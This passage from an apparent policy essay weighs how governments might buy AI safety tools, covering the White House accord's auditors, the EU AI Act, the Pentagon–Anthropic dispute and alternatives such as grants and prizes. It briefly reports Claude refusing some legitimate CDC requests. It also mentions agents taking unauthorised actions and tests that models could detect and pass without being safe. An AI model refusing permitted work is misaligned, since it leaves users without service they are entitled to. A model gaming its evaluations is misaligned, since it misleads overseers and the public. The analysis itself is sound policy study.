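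CAISI's access is entirely voluntary and depends on politics as well as on the companies. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed under Trump. According to Axios, one director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days. Testing still continued and then expanded, so the political change has so far done less damage than many expected.

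### Customers for safety tools

Norway's carbon capture suppliers met their targets and then waited years for a customer. For AI safety tools, the closest thing to a promise of demand is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of protection. Each company is to have technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies then accepted:

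| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The accord covers the same behaviour as the invented forecasting tool. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". Companies that have promised to prevent this, and their auditors, need to know how often it happens.

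However, a company can keep the promise without buying anything new. The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single test method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and if it dislikes the results of a strict tool, it can hire an auditor who uses a more lenient one. The market is also very small, with six customers, so a supplier would lose a third of it if two of them built their own tools.

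Common standards would help, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to write them. A standard that required forecasts of unauthorised actions would create immediate demand for such forecasts. But companies that write their own standards have an interest in choosing ones they already meet. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

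An 18-month procurement that began now would end in mid-2028, long after the first standards, so the first audits will have to use existing methods. The companies could add new tools when they revise the standards, if the accord still matters by then.

Laws may be a more reliable source of demand. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed a law under which the state will validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would include independent evaluation. If California's validation process tested whether auditors could find planted faults, for example, auditors would have to buy or build tools for finding them.

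The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so a pre-commercial procurement that produced a clearly better test could raise what the law expects of every developer it covers, even if none of them had agreed to buy the test.

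Even so, the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them use their own software. The European Commission would have to accept that a supplier's test was the new state of the art, and a developer could dispute that. Mongstad is an encouraging precedent because the methods developed there for measuring harmful emissions helped later projects meet Norwegian limits. Those projects needed permits before starting, which gave them a strong reason to use the methods.

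### When the customer wants fewer limits

The discussion so far assumes that a public buyer wants AI to be safer. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows a government using its power as a customer to remove limits that a developer had set.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for Pentagon users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

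On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. At a meeting in February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. That afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence work. Other defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

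The government had a serious argument against letting suppliers add limits of their own. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and elected leaders answer for how they do it. If each supplier could add limits, a private company would have a veto over lawful operations. Soldiers also need to know that a system will work when they use it, and a company that trains restrictions into a model could add more later. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, and there was no evidence in the record of bad faith, but such a delay would be harder for an army to tolerate.

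On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

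A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech, and had denied it a fair process. The two restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and once the Pentagon had installed Claude, the company could neither access it nor see how it was used. The government had kept negotiating after calling the company a danger, and was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before it did not require a bad motive.

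On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

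Lin accepted the government's strongest point, that it may choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic told the appeals court that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, so the government's main leverage came from its power over other companies' purchases.

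A government could use the same leverage to demand more safety instead. It would have to avoid the procedural mistakes that Lin found, and it could not use the leverage to punish criticism. But Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions before it refused anything, which shows that pressure from a large customer works.

The dispute also shows why it matters who writes the specification. A defence ministry would count an agent's refusal of a lawful order as a failure, while a civil liberties regulator might consider it a failure for the agent to obey some orders. Both could say they want to prevent unauthorised actions, and both could use the same monitoring tool. A research contract that requires only that an agent do what its user permits would help a government control its AI without placing any limit on the government.

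A PCP can reduce this danger but not remove it. Several public bodies with different missions could write the specification together, so that no single body could quietly redefine safety. The contracts could require suppliers to publish the test methods, which would stay available if a later government lost interest. The call-back right lets the buyer act against a supplier that misuses the results, but it does not protect against misuse by the buyer.

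### Safety research that speeds up AI or changes nothing

Work on safety can make AI more capable or easier to sell. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from research on making AI follow human intentions, and it also made language models much more useful to ordinary customers. The Institute for Progress welcomes such effects, arguing that lower risk may be necessary for rapid progress to continue.

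The overall effect is uncertain. Suppose agents in public offices take an unauthorised action in 4% of sessions, and better forecasts help ministries choose agents that do so in 2%. If the ministries then gain the confidence to run three times as many sessions, the number of unauthorised actions rises by half. The extra sessions may be worth running for the useful work they do, but the purchase has not reduced harm.

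The risk of speeding up AI varies between projects. Protecting model weights against theft does little to improve a model. A method for making agents follow instructions reliably improves the product directly, and a company could also use a forecasting tool to train its next agent. Buyers who worry about this risk should favour security and measurement, though measurement can also help developers.

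Public money may also replace private money. If CAISI paid a company €10 million for alignment computing and the company cut its own safety budget by €6 million, total safety spending would rise by only €4 million. The buyer would struggle to detect this because it does not know what the company would otherwise have spent. Subsidised computing is especially vulnerable because chips are interchangeable and a company can move its own to other projects.

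Public money is more likely to add something if it funds the basic research that companies neglect, although that research is harder to specify. A buyer could also pay outsiders instead of developers, or pay a developer only for results it publishes.

The hypothetical procurement has only eight suppliers, too few to measure its effect by comparing winners with narrow losers, as the Air Force study did. A government that wanted such evidence would need to run many small competitions and keep the applicants' scores.

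### Other uses for the same money

The alternatives differ in what they demand of the buyer as well as in cost:

| Instrument | What it does better than a PCP | Main weakness for AI safety | Who has used or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Supports questions that nobody can yet test | Produces papers more often than usable tools | The UK-led Alignment Project |
| Prizes | Pays only for success and attracts unexpected entrants | Entrants need their own money and equipment | Institute for Progress; ARIA |
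| Advance market commitment | Gives a successful supplier a customer | Needs a target that stays valid for years | Kraprayoon |
| Safety conditions on government contracts | Uses money the government already spends | Needs an agreed test, and a later government can reverse it | Americans for Responsible Innovation; OpenAI |
| Regulation | Binds companies that want no public money | Works badly before good methods exist | The EU; Illinois and California |

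Grants remain the best choice for research on aligning systems more capable than today's. The Alignment Project's funding averages at most £450,000 per project. At that rate, €20 million would pay for nearly 40 projects, compared with eight designs and two finished tools from the hypothetical PCP. Most of the 40 might produce nothing useful, but a buyer that cannot describe success has no sound way to choose among eight suppliers either.

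Prizes suit problems with a clear answer. The Institute for Progress proposes small prizes for tasks such as working out from a data centre's power use what its chips are doing. It also proposes a larger contest that would give each team a small cluster and a research budget. Teams would sign mock agreements limiting how they use their chips, then win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test verification technology against people with a motive to cheat. US agencies have the power to run prize competitions, and private donors can fund them. But the larger contest would be close to a PCP in cost and effort, because it would involve research budgets, elimination rounds and free hardware.

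Advance market commitments would provide the missing customer, but past ones were far larger. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a forum post, lists $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines and $925 million for carbon dioxide removal. Software costs less to develop than a vaccine, so a smaller commitment might be enough. With €20 million, a buyer could promise each of two suppliers €2 million a year for five years.

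Ho and Taylor (2021) argue in *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* that these commitments work best when the basic research is complete, the milestones are clear and several firms could succeed. They have in mind fields where a buyer can plan five to seven years ahead, but an AI target can go out of date in months, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. For quantum computing, they suggest fixing the total sum and letting a joint body of industry and government revise the specification every year. That could work for AI, though firms hoping to sell would help decide what the buyer wanted.

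Ho and Taylor treat NASA's cargo flights as a successful advance market commitment. Because NASA also funded the development, the programme is better evidence for combining research funding with a promise to buy. Among AI safety goals, protecting model weights best suits this combination, because the buyer can describe the result it wants and governments need the protection themselves.

Governments could put safety conditions in ordinary contracts, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May 2026, without spending research money. They might, for example, buy AI services only from companies that let outsiders test their models. OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework with what the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "procurement gate", presumably a rule that companies must meet the framework's requirements before they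 can sell to the government. The institute warns that the gate, like the proposed audits, depends on other steps that OpenAI's plan does not spell out. Purchasing officers cannot apply a safety condition until someone has decided how to test whether a company meets it.

Conditions on government purchases can influence leading AI developers that research contracts don't reach, because these companies want to sell to governments. The conditions influence a company only to the extent that it values the sale, and governments can change them suddenly. Hegseth's order of January 2026 imposed a condition on AI contracts that barred suppliers from adding their own limits.

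Regulation applies whether or not a company wants public business. It could also make developers pay for safety work, leaving public research money for other uses. But legislators have to know what to require. If a law demanded a test that models could detect and pass without being safe, companies would spend money on it and the public would be falsely reassured. A government could use a PCP to develop and compare tests first, then write the best one into its contracts or rules. It would have to announce this plan early, since suppliers and investors would put more money into the tests if they expected a law to require them.
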